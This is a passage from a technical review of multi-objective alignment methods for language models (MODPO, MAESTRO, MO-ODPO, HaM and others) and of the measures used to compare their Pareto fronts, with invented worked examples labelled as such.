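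They scored these fronts with reward models trained on the same dataset, including the ones that supplied MODPO's margins. MORLHF trained directly against all of these scorers, whereas MODPO learned overall preference from the human comparisons. If the choice of scorers favoured either method on overall preference, it should have favoured MORLHF. When most of the weight was on factuality or completeness, some MODPO models learned to copy passages from the source text. Copying avoids invented facts and missing information, so an answer that merely repeats its source can score highly on either attribute.

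They tested models every tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and plotted only the results that were on a front. Their fronts therefore show the best checkpoints from each training run, chosen using the same scores that are plotted. This probably makes every method look better than it is, because one lucky score is enough to put a checkpoint on the front.

The claim about computing cost is easier to check. The table gives the GPU hours needed to train one language model.

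| Task | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

MODPO uses a little under a third of MORLHF's compute on both tasks. Training six safety models would take about 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. But each new preference vector still needs its own training run, so total compute rises with every vector added.

There is little independent evidence for MODPO. Lee and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and neither did Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. The latter paper cites another group's experiments, in which MODPO had limited success in aligning a model to different objectives.

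### Training one model for every preference

A single model can cover the whole front if it takes the preference vector as an input. Users can then change the trade-off by changing the vector, and developers train and store only one model. The main methods differ in where the vector enters the model and how the model learns to respond to it.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt. Developers score a set of responses with the reward models, write each response's scores into its prompt, and fine-tune the model to produce that response. The model learns what a response with given helpfulness and harmlessness scores looks like. Later training stages generate new responses, discard the weaker ones and fine-tune on the rest. To use the trained model, developers need a rule that turns a preference vector into target scores, which requires knowing each reward's range.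 Gupta and colleagues found that RiC's front spread out early but then stopped improving, and they suspect that supervised fine-tuning is the cause.

Panacea, also from 2024, builds the preference vector into the network. Developers often fine-tune by adding a small correction to each layer's parameters. Panacea writes each correction as a combination of components, each with its own scaling factor, and sets some of these factors to the user's weights, so a new preference vector rescales parts of the correction throughout the network. Panacea trains on random preference vectors, with extra emphasis on those that put all the weight on one attribute.

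MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, writes the preference vector itself into the prompt and trains with DPO on the model's own responses:

1. Draw a preference vector at random and add it to the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Have the model write two responses.
3. Score both with the reward models, which do not see the added weights, and calculate each response's weighted sum.
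4. Label the response with the higher sum as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

The random draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate weights that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how even the weights tend to be. With α = 1, all preference vectors are equally likely. Smaller values make lopsided weights more likely, and larger values make balanced ones more likely.

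Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a summarization task with rewards for quality and factual consistency. At both sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated every baseline's except that of soups of experts trained with the same kind of DPO. Those experts scored highest on each attribute alone, but the soups between them made worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO.

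MO-ODPO was trained on the same reward models that scored these fronts, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to exploit such reward models. As a further check, they had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses. A method won only if it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, and the verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was reversed. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than each baseline's.

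α affected the front differently on the two tasks. On the Anthropic data, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarization, a high α moved the results for all preference vectors towards one point.

### The collapsed MO-ODPO front

The way MO-ODPO labels its pairs may explain why its front collapsed when Lee and colleagues re-implemented it. Suppose the model generates two responses with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The first is preferred under any weights, so the pair doesn't teach the model to respond to them. If the scores are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.9), the preferred response changes when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.6, and the model can learn to respond to the weights. If the starting model rarely generates pairs that conflict in this way, it has few examples to learn this from, which could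 leave little spread along the front.

Different reward scales could have the same effect, because the reward that varies most would determine nearly every label. Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards to rule this out. They also tried three learning rates, three values of α and two of β, so a single poor setting is unlikely to explain the collapse.

Lee and colleagues attribute their lack of spread to a smaller model, shorter training and lighter fine-tuning, but the results of Gupta and colleagues give less support to the first two explanations. Gupta and colleagues reported a strong front with PaLM 2 XXS, the smaller of their two models, although it is unclear how its size compares with LLaMA-2-7B. Their main runs lasted two epochs and Lee and colleagues trained for four, but epochs on different datasets are not the same amount of training. The lighter fine-tuning is harder to dismiss,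 but nobody has isolated its effect. Gupta and colleagues released no code that Lee and colleagues could run, and the two groups also used different data for these runs.

### MAESTRO: training on the preferences served worst

With a fixed α, developers have to guess which preference vectors will be hard to learn. Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO shifts the distribution during training toward the preference vectors on which the model is currently doing worst.

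They give an argument for this that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose 10% of preference vectors are hard. Model P scores 1.2 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones, while model Q scores 1.0 and 0.5. P has the higher average, 1.11 against 0.95, so training for the average favours it even though it serves the hard preferences worse. MAESTRO's objective looks at the worst case instead:

maximise over models the minimum over α of the average weighted reward, with preference vectors drawn from Dirichlet(α)

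Here each attribute has its own α, so the distribution can lean towards one of them. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each attribute. Each round of training has two parts:

1. The model answers eight prompts, each with a preference vector from the current distribution. MAESTRO scores every answer relative to the others in the batch, so that an attribute with larger numbers does not dominate, and then applies the weights. It then multiplies each attribute's α by e^(−ηg), where η is a step size and g is positive if preference vectors that emphasise that attribute have been scoring above average. Attributes with below-average results therefore gain weight in the next draw.
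2. The model answers 64 more prompts with preference vectors from the updated distribution, and PPO trains it on the weighted sum of the original rewards.

Limits on α keep the distribution spread over a neighbourhood, because picking the single worst preference vector each time would make the target change abruptly.

"Worst" means the lowest weighted score, not the largest shortfall from what is possible. In the invented table of five models, the best available score is 0.9 with all the weight on harmlessness, 0.8 with all of it on helpfulness, and only 0.6 with equal weights. Even a model that matched the best available score at every weighting would therefore score lowest near equal weights, and Lee and colleagues find that their distribution concentrates on balanced preferences. They also concede that the batch-relative scores make the update a heuristic rather than an exact solution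 to the worst-case problem.

The experiments give this some support. On Anthropic's data, an α of 5 was the best of three fixed choices for the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. A model trained on one pair could also follow instructions about the other without further training. It covered four to five times the starting model's range with the same prompts.

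The table shows their training costs for a harmlessness and helpfulness front on BeaverTails, using an A100 graphics processor.

| Method | What it trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | eleven models | 101.94 |
| Panacea | one model, with some parameters for each attribute | 20.37 |
| RiC | one model, in several stages | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | two experts | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | two experts | 18.53 |
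| MAESTRO | one model, in one epoch | 8.95 |

MORLHF and rewarded soups both work out to 9.27 hours per model, so MAESTRO takes about as long as one ordinary run. It saves time only by needing fewer runs, and the gap with MORLHF is elevenfold because MORLHF was run for eleven preference vectors. A developer who wanted only three MORLHF models would save about two-thirds of the compute by using MAESTRO instead. These hours are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 4.0 hours for a MODPO model, because the two groups used different amounts of data and different training setups.

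Lee and colleagues scored the main fronts for all these methods with the reward models used in training. They also re-scored the responses with other reward models.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

MORLHF, MODPO, MO-ODPO, Panacea and MAESTRO all rely on a weighted sum, so they can all miss undominated models like the invented M6. Likewise, if three models score (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0), the middle one never has the highest weighted sum. With weights that add up to 1, its sum is always 0.4, while one of the other two always reaches at least 0.5.

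As with M6, a coin flip between the middle model's neighbours does better, here averaging (0.5, 0.5), so missing that model matters only if mixing is not allowed. But if the second attribute is harmlessness, a developer could reasonably rule out mixing and prefer the middle model despite its lower averages. The coin flip gives a dangerous answer to half of the risky prompts, while the middle model might give every user the same guarded reply.

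Without a KL penalty, changing the weights also can't reliably produce the points between the ends of a straight front, even though every point on it is supported. Suppose the only possible responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a model can give them in any proportion. The front is then the straight line between those two points. Any weight above 0.5 on the first attribute leads the model to give only the first response, and any weight below 0.5 leads it to give only the second.

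He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, saw a similar pattern in a simulation where a fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, with a separate reward for each. They ran PPO on nine weighted sums of the two rewards, and one reward often dominated instead of the two being balanced according to the weights.

The KL penalty softens this effect. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the formula for the best solution produces the proportions below. Each number is the proportion of the time the model gives the first response, which is also its average score on the first attribute.

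| Weight on the first attribute | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With the smaller β, the points cluster at both ends of the front, while with the larger β they are evenly spread but never reach the ends. Evenly spaced preference vectors therefore do not guarantee evenly spaced points, and a gap in a plotted front may come from the choice of weights rather than a lack of good models.

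He and colleagues train a single model, MOC, that reads the preference vector from the prompt. They keep the weighted sum but add a penalty when the model's average rewards differ too much from the preference vector. At each step they rebalance the two goals, aiming for an update that improves both. In the fishing simulation, MOC's solutions lay on the front and close to the requested proportions. However, the penalty treats a weight of 0.7 as a target reward of 0.7, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

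*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* introduces MOPO, which uses minimum scores instead of weights. It maximises one attribute while keeping each of the others above its minimum. If the second attribute must score at least 0.3, the best of the three models above is (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum would choose. If mixing is allowed, sending 70% of prompts to the (1, 0) model and the rest to the (0, 1) model does better, scoring (0.7, 0.3). Suitable weights would usually lead to the same solution, but minimum scores are still useful because a developer can state a minimum level of harmlessness without knowing which weight would produce it. MOPO trains directly on preference pairs, and in tests on human preference data, its models, with several billion parameters, dominated the baselines.

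## How can one front be compared with another?

Each method described so far produces a set of models, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of points. The comparison is easiest when one set is better everywhere. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) says that front A dominates front B if, for every point on B, some point on A dominates it. On a plot of two attributes, B then lies below and to the left of A.

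The HaM paper compares its own method with RiC and with SCA, a simpler method that fine-tunes one model for each preference vector on reward-weighted examples. HaM trains five output layers on one shared network, and each layer acts as a separate model with its own trade-off. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the paper reports three set-ups, which differed in the size of the starting model and in whether it got extra training on generated responses. HaM dominated both other methods in one set-up and only SCA in another. In the third, no method dominated any other. With humor as a third attribute, all the fronts crossed in one of three set-ups.

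Mukherjee and colleagues judge the methods largely by counting such wins. Across four combinations of attributes, with three set-ups each, HaM dominated a rival in 16 of 24 comparisons, and they report no case of a rival dominating HaM. This is good evidence that HaM is often clearly ahead, but it doesn't show which method is better in the other eight comparisons, where the answer may depend on what the user wants.

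When neither front dominates, describing the range in which each is ahead is more useful than giving a single verdict. For example, front A might have two models, scoring (1, 4) and (4, 1) on two attributes, while front B has a single model at (2.5, 2.5). If a developer needs at least 2 on both attributes, only B has a suitable model. If users care almost entirely about one attribute, A serves them better.

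### Dominance with many attributes

As the number of attributes grows, one model is less likely to dominate another. Suppose two models are equally likely to score higher on any attribute, and their scores on different attributes are independent. A given model wins on all K attributes with probability (1/2)^K. Either model could be the winner, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^K. The last column gives the average number of models, out of eleven such models, that no other model dominates.

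| Attributes | Chance that one of two models dominates | Undominated models out of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10.9 |

With ten attributes, nearly every model is on the empirical front, so being on it means very little. A model that is much better overall can still dominate another, but a small shortfall on any one attribute prevents this, even if the shortfall is due to chance.

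Real attributes are not independent. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses from their starting model in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness models did so for only 26% of pairs, humor and helpfulness for 36% to 38%, and summary quality and faithfulness for 44%. Ignoring ties, one response dominates another exactly when both models rank it higher, so dominance between single responses was rarer than the 50% expected by chance. Dominance is more common when attributes rise and fall together, so ten attributes that all roughly measure writing quality would behave more like one or two.

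### Hypervolume

Since dominance often gives no answer, researchers usually reduce each front to a number. The most common choice is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with three or more attributes) that the front's points dominate, measured from a reference point in the worst corner. Each model defines a rectangle between the reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For two models it is

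hypervolume = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the distances of the first model's two scores above the reference point, and a₂ and b₂ are the same for the second model. The last term subtracts the overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice.

The invented models M1, M2 and M4 from the earlier table have a hypervolume of 0.48, measured from (0, 0). Adding M6 raises it to 0.50, although no preference vector ranks M6 first. Adding the dominated models M3 and M5 leaves the hypervolume unchanged. Models in a dent of the front therefore increase hypervolume, even though no weighted sum ranks them first.

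The exact hypervolume formula becomes slow for large sets of models because it adds or subtracts the overlap of every subset. Five models have 31 non-empty subsets, and twenty have over a million. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a faster estimate that averages over random directions, but they didn't need it for HaM's five models.

If one front dominates another, its hypervolume is at least as large, provided the reference point is no better than any model on any attribute. Stretching an axis multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so it changes the numbers but not the ranking of the methods. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, point out that hypervolume also depends on the range of scores a task allows. Hypervolumes from different studies therefore can't be compared.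 For harmlessness and helpfulness, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, report a hypervolume of 129.16 for their own method, against MAESTRO's 10.59, but they used different prompts and reward models.

### The choice of reference point

A front can have a larger hypervolume than another without dominating it, and when two fronts cross, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. Suppose front A has two models, scoring (1, 4) and (4, 1), and front B has one model, scoring (2.5, 2.5). Measured from (0, 0), A has the larger hypervolume, at 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 against 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 for B. If the reference point is (1, 1), A's hypervolume falls to 0, because each of its models scores only 1 on one attribute, while B's is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

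For a reference point at (r, r), with r no higher than 1, the two hypervolumes are

A: (1 − r)(7 − r)  B: (2.5 − r)²

The hypervolumes of A and B are equal at r = 0.25. Below that, A's is larger, because a lower reference point gives more credit to models that are extreme on one attribute. The size of A's lead also changes with r. Its hypervolume is 12% larger than B's with a reference point of (0, 0), 31% larger with (−1, −1) and only 3% larger with (−100, −100). A claim such as Xie and colleagues' improvement of 18.5% over the previous best method is therefore hard to interpret without the reference point.

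Takeshita and colleagues, who train models to write circuit designs, use zero as a natural reference point. They score each circuit's power use, delay and area relative to a known good design. A score of 1 means as good as that design, and a score approaches 0 only as the circuit gets arbitrarily bad. Reward model scores have no such zero, so researchers usually take the reference point from the results. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use the worst score on each attribute across all their experiments. Lee and colleagues use the worst score on each attribute across all methods and preference vectors, then lower it by a tenth of the range so that models with the worst score still count a little.

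Under these rules, adding a weak method can reverse the ranking of two stronger ones. With only A and B, Lee and colleagues' rule puts the reference point at (0.7, 0.7), and B scores higher than A, 3.24 to 1.89. Adding a third method whose only model scores (0, 0) moves the reference point to (−0.4, −0.4), and A then scores higher than B, 10.36 to 8.41. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the reference point before they choose the baselines and checking whether the ranking holds at several other reference points.

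### Measures that use the preference vector

Hypervolume does not depend on which preference vector produced which point. A method would keep the same hypervolume if it gave its most harmless model to users who asked for helpfulness and its most helpful model to users who asked for harmlessness. Several other measures check whether users get what they ask for. Researchers run the method on a grid of preference vectors and, for each vector, compute the weighted sum of the resulting scores using the same weights.

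- **Inner product** is the average of these weighted sums over the grid, so higher is better.
- **Worst-preference return**, which Lee and colleagues call minimum scalarized return, is the lowest weighted sum on the grid. Again, higher is better.
- **Preference gap** is the highest weighted sum minus the lowest, so lower is better.
- **Preference compliance** is the average cosine similarity between the preference vector and the vector of scores. It equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction.

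The table shows these measures for fronts A and B, using eleven preference vectors whose weights change in steps of 0.1 and assuming that each user gets the best model on the front for their weights. It also includes inverted generational distance, which the next part explains.

| Measure | Front A | Front B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 7 | 6.25 | A |
| Hypervolume from (1, 1) | 0 | 2.25 | B |
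| Inner product | 3.32 | 2.50 | A |
| Worst-preference return | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| Preference gap | 1.5 | 0 | B |
| Preference compliance | 0.97 | 0.86 | A |
| Inverted generational distance | 0.71 | 1.41 | A |

Inner product is the measure closest to what a user would notice. If each user of front A got the wrong one of its two models, the inner product would fall from 3.32 to 1.68. But because it is an average, it can be high even when the method does badly on some group of preference vectors.

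Worst-preference return detects such a group, but it depends on a single point of the grid. The preference gap has a more basic weakness, since B gets a perfect gap of zero only because its one model ignores the preference vector. Lee and colleagues warn about this case and read the gap together with the worst-preference return and the plot.

Both of those measures also depend on the arbitrary zero of each reward model. Adding 10 to every score on the first attribute changes nothing about the models, but the preference gap becomes 10 for both fronts, so B loses its advantage. The worst-preference return becomes 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so the tie disappears. The inner product rises by 5 for each front, so the difference between them stays the same.

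Preference compliance is even more sensitive to the zero point. At equal weights, a model that scores (−1, −1) balances the two attributes perfectly but gets a compliance of −1. Models at (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 10) both get a perfect 1, because the cosine ignores the vector's length. Tan and colleagues used compliance to evaluate PLC, a reinforcement learning method that allows a loss on one attribute when the others gain enough. In one test with equal weights, PLC's average rewards were 1.93 and 0.18, which gives a compliance of 0.77. Adding 5 to both would raise it to 0.99. They report that PLC's compliance stayed above 0.9 on BeaverTails, but that figure means little unless the zero points are known.

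Tan and colleagues also report maximum spread, which measures how far apart a front's most extreme scores are. PLC's was 1.4 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.6. A wide range of trade-offs is useful, but a set of models that all perform badly can also have a large spread.

Measures based on preference vectors don't work directly for HaM, because it trains its five models without such vectors. Researchers would first need a rule for deciding which user gets which model.

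### Pseudo-fronts

Inverted generational distance averages the distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest point of the method under test. Lower values are better. A method does well if it has a model near every part of the reference front, so the measure combines quality with coverage.

Since the true front is unknown, Tan and colleagues pool the results of all the methods they evaluated and keep the non-dominated points, which are often called a pseudo-front. This front can only be as good as the best methods in the comparison, so a method at zero distance from it has matched its competitors but may not have reached the true front.

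A pseudo-front also makes each method's score depend on which other methods are included. With only fronts A and B, all three points are undominated and form the pseudo-front. A's distance is 0.71 and B's is 1.41. Suppose a third method adds models at (2.2, 2.8), (2.4, 2.6), (2.6, 2.4) and (2.8, 2.2). None of these dominates A's or B's models, but they add four points to the middle of the pseudo-front, where B is. A's distance rises to 1.35 and B's falls to 0.77, so the ranking reverses. Unlike with hypervolume, stretching one axis can also change the ranking.

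Takeshita and colleagues use a pseudo-front differently, as the denominator of a ratio. For each circuit problem, they pool the solutions from all models and trials and report relative hypervolume, which is a method's hypervolume divided by the pool's. They do this because raw hypervolumes from different problems have different scales. The pool doesn't affect how methods rank on any one problem, but it can change their ranking when researchers average the ratios over problems. Suppose method X has hypervolumes of 8 and 4 on two problems, method Y has 6 and 7, and the pool has 10 on both. The average ratios are 0.60 for X and 0.65 for Y. If a new method raises the pool's hypervolume on the second problem to 20, the averages become 0.50 and 0.475, and X is ahead.

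A reference front from separate training runs would avoid some of this. Takeshita and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning work that trained a specialist for each environment and built the reference from those specialists. They rejected this approach for their own benchmark because it would mean training a specialist language model for every problem. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a set of MORLHF runs could serve as the reference, although a method that beats those runs would show that the reference was too weak.

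### How the measures rank real methods

Lee and colleagues report four of these measures for MAESTRO and four other methods, giving the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. The first table covers harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-preference return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 0.976 ± 0.018 | 0.293 ± 0.019 | 2.032 ± 0.041 |
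| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 1.124 ± 0.021 | 0.407 ± 0.018 | 2.003 ± 0.048 |
| RiC | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 0.828 ± 0.044 | 0.024 ± 0.078 | 2.162 ± 0.148 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 0.766 ± 0.055 | 0.315 ± 0.071 | 1.245 ± 0.066 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 1.320 ± 0.040 | 0.760 ± 0.029 | 1.161 ± 0.016 |

MAESTRO is best on every measure, and its hypervolume lead of 1.1 over Bone Soups is several times the spread between seeds. It also leads on all four measures for humor and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.867 against 6.976 for Bone Soups. The choice of measure hardly matters when all the measures agree and the lead is this large, but it matters more further down the table. Panacea has a higher hypervolume than RiC but a lower inner product. Panacea's gap is almost as small as MAESTRO's, but its worst-preference return is less than half of MAESTRO's.

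The summarization task, with summary quality and faithfulness as the attributes, gives a less tidy picture.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-preference return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 ± 0.014 | −0.274 ± 0.006 | 1.958 ± 0.039 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 ± 0.024 | −0.184 ± 0.004 | 2.256 ± 0.042 |
| RiC | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 ± 0.024 | −0.244 ± 0.012 | 1.324 ± 0.057 |
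| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.670 ± 0.015 | −0.618 ± 0.041 | 3.139 ± 0.035 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 0.604 ± 0.041 | −0.282 ± 0.028 | 2.153 ± 0.214 |

Panacea has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods and the highest inner product. The other two columns help explain this. Adding the gap to the worst-preference return gives each method's highest weighted sum across preference vectors, which is 2.52 for Panacea and 2.07 for Bone Soups. Panacea also has the lowest worst-preference return. It seems to do very well for some users and badly for others, and the high scores are enough to raise its average. Points that are high on one attribute and near the bottom on the other add little to the hypervolume because their rectangles are long but thin.

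MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, but it leads Bone Soups by only 0.008 and its own hypervolume varied by 0.111 between seeds, so the two methods are tied on this measure. Bone Soups has the better inner product and worst-preference return. Lee and colleagues attribute the unclear results to the attributes, which barely conflict on this task. Many of the preference vectors produced models that others dominated, so the fronts showed little trade-off.

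Neither table includes MORLHF.

Xie and colleagues found a similar disagreement on a safety task with helpfulness and harmlessness as the attributes. They compared methods that adjust a language model's output as it generates text. GenARM uses a small reward model for each attribute to steer a frozen language model, and MOD combines the predictions of several fine-tuned models. GenARM had the higher hypervolume, 97.68 against 88.73, but MOD had the higher inner product, 2.36 against 1.78. Xie and colleagues' own method, UniARM, scored higher than both on each measure.

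### Why an empirical front looks better than it is

Tan and colleagues' tests indicate how noisy a model's coordinates are. The helpfulness scores that a language model gave to PLC's answers varied by about 2 points between prompts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Averaging over 500 prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.09. That figure covers only the choice of prompts, not the differences between training runs, which Lee and colleagues' five seeds do capture.

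Keeping only the non-dominated points biases the front when scores are noisy. Suppose eleven models have the same true scores on two attributes, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, three of the eleven will look non-dominated because of lucky errors, and the best score on each attribute will be about 0.16 too high. Non-dominated points always slope downwards from left to right, so the plot will also appear to show a trade-off between the attributes even though none exists.

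The bias grows with the number of points. If each of the eleven training runs supplied ten equally good checkpoints, the best of the 110 scores on each attribute would be about 0.25 too high. A method with a hundred points that each take little compute therefore has an advantage over an equally good method with eleven points that each take a lot. If all the models answer the same prompts, part of the error moves every point in the same direction, and only the part that differs between models produces this bias.

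Luck can also affect the fronts in HaM's evaluation. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 200 prompts into clusters and, following the RiC paper, plotted one point for each combination of model and cluster. The front can then consist of points from whichever clusters were easiest to answer well. All the methods were tested on the same clusters, so this doesn't obviously favour HaM. But a user who picks a model from the front can't ask it only easy questions, so no user could get the trade-offs the front shows.

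They also prove a bound on the error when hypervolume is estimated from a small random batch, as in HaM's training. The bound grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of attributes, and shrinks with the square root of the batch size. For five models, two attributes and their batch size of 8, the 95% confidence bound is 5.8, although hypervolume can be at most 1. The real error is surely much smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with this bound would take a batch of about 26,500 examples.

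To correct for selection, researchers can divide the prompts into two sets. They use the first set to decide which models are on the front, then score only those models on the second set and report the new scores. The lucky errors from the first set don't carry over, so the points move back towards their true positions on average. Some will turn out to be dominated. These should stay on the plot, because removing them would be a second round of selection, based on the same scores that are being reported. Lee and colleagues took a similar precaution with the baselines, choosing the settings for Panacea and MO-ODPO on test data that they left out of the final evaluation.

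Even after this split, hypervolume remains slightly too high, because it depends on the best of several noisy points in each part of the plot. Worst-preference return is slightly too low because it depends on the worst of several noisy scores, and the preference gap is too large. Inner product is a plain average, so noise does not bias it, provided that the preference vector determines the model before anyone sees the scores. Using more prompts reduces all three biases. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much of a lead comes from the seed.

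## How do the checkpoints of a training run compare across attributes?

Developers usually save checkpoints at regular intervals during training. If they score every checkpoint on the same attributes and join the points in order, the training run appears as a path through attribute space. In their language-model plots, Rame and colleagues show one path for the expert trained on the first reward, one for the expert trained on the second, and one for a model trained on the average of the two rewards.

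### A training run as a path

The table follows an invented run. Higher scores are better.

| Step | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Compared with the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.58 | better on both |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.62 | better on both |
| 600 | 0.70 | 0.50 | more helpful, less harmless |
| 800 | 0.66 | 0.45 | worse on both |

Up to step 400, each checkpoint dominates the one before it, so training improves the model whatever weights a user has. Between steps 400 and 600, the model becomes more helpful but less harmless, which suits only users who put more than about 0.55 of the weight on helpfulness. The last 200 steps make the model worse for everyone, so a developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. The run's own empirical front consists of steps 400 and 600.

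We can't tell from the two checkpoints alone whether the tradeoff between steps 400 and 600 follows the Pareto front or lies behind it. If another run produced a model at (0.72, 0.58), the first run would have lost more harmlessness than necessary.

Whether a checkpoint appears to have regressed also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Step 600 dominates step 0, so a developer who compared only those two would find no regression, even though harmlessness had fallen by 0.12 from its peak.

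How much a training run can improve some attributes without worsening others depends partly on the starting model. In their captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues started from a model already trained on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. Averaging five experts, including one for CIDEr, improved every measure except CIDEr. In another task, locating objects in images, training on small objects reduced accuracy on large ones. A model trained on all sizes together performed about as well as it did at the start.

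### When one attribute falls as the others rise

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied what they call cross-objective interference, where some attributes improve during training while others get worse. They compared nine ways of combining several attributes into one training signal. Five combine the rewards, including linear scalarization and methods that change the weights during training. The other four combine the gradients, the directions in parameter space that would improve each attribute fastest.

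In the main experiments, small language models learned to solve maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules scored each response 0 or 1 on each attribute, so a fall in a score could not come from a learned reward model's mistakes.

| Starting model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | With eight of the nine algorithms, conciseness and clarity improved but accuracy suffered. The ninth, PAMA, failed to learn. |
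| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | Accuracy fell from its peak with nearly every algorithm. |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Seven algorithms improved all three attributes. Only linear scalarization lost accuracy, and PAMA again failed to learn. |
| Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Accuracy fell on every model except Qwen3-8B-Base. |

The starting model mattered more than the algorithm, so a method that avoids regressions on one model may not avoid them on another.

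Researchers often attribute such losses to conflicting gradients, where an update that improves one attribute directly harms another. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients of each pair of attributes on three models. The gradients mostly pointed in similar or unrelated directions, so conflicting gradients don't explain the drops in accuracy.

### Why the total can rise while accuracy falls

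Lu and Jiang's explanation starts from a small training update that favours responses with a high combined score s. To a first approximation, the average score on attribute m changes by

change in attribute m ≈ η × average over prompts of Cov(r_m, s)

Here η is the size of the update, r_m is a response's score on attribute m, and Cov is the covariance over the responses the model currently gives to a prompt. The covariance is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to score high on attribute m.

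The update multiplies the probability of each response with combined score s by e^(ηs), as in the known solution to the KL-penalised problem with η in place of 1/β. When η is small, this factor is about 1 + η(s − average s) after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with above-average scores therefore become more likely and the rest less likely, and the average of r_m changes by about η times the covariance of r_m and s.

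With linear scalarization, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m Var(r_m) + (sum of w_j Cov(r_m, r_j) over the other attributes j)

An attribute's own variance is never negative, so the attribute falls only when its negative covariance with the other attributes outweighs that variance. The covariances depend on the model's current responses, so their signs can change during training.

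An invented example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose a model answers a maths problem in one of three ways. A long correct solution scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness and clarity. A short wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for the other two. A rambling wrong answer scores 0 on all three. With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The table shows the share of each response after repeated updates with η = 1.

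| Updates | Long and correct | Short and wrong | Rambling and wrong | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 15% | 41% | 44% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 11% | 78% | 11% | 0.56 |
| 9 | 5% | 93% | 2% | 0.64 |

At first, the correct solution's 0.33 is well above the average, so accuracy improves along with everything else. After about three updates, the average rises above 0.33, and accuracy falls from then on. The combined score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

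A small change to the starting model prevents the fall in accuracy. If 1% of its responses are already short, clear and correct, with a combined score of 1, and 79% are rambling, accuracy rises throughout, from 11% to 67% after nine updates. Training has little to reinforce when the model almost never gives short, clear and correct responses.

This fits one of the conditions in Lu and Jiang's account of why models differ. They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which bounds how far a model can be from the best attainable score when its gradient is small:

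½ × ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ × (V* − V)

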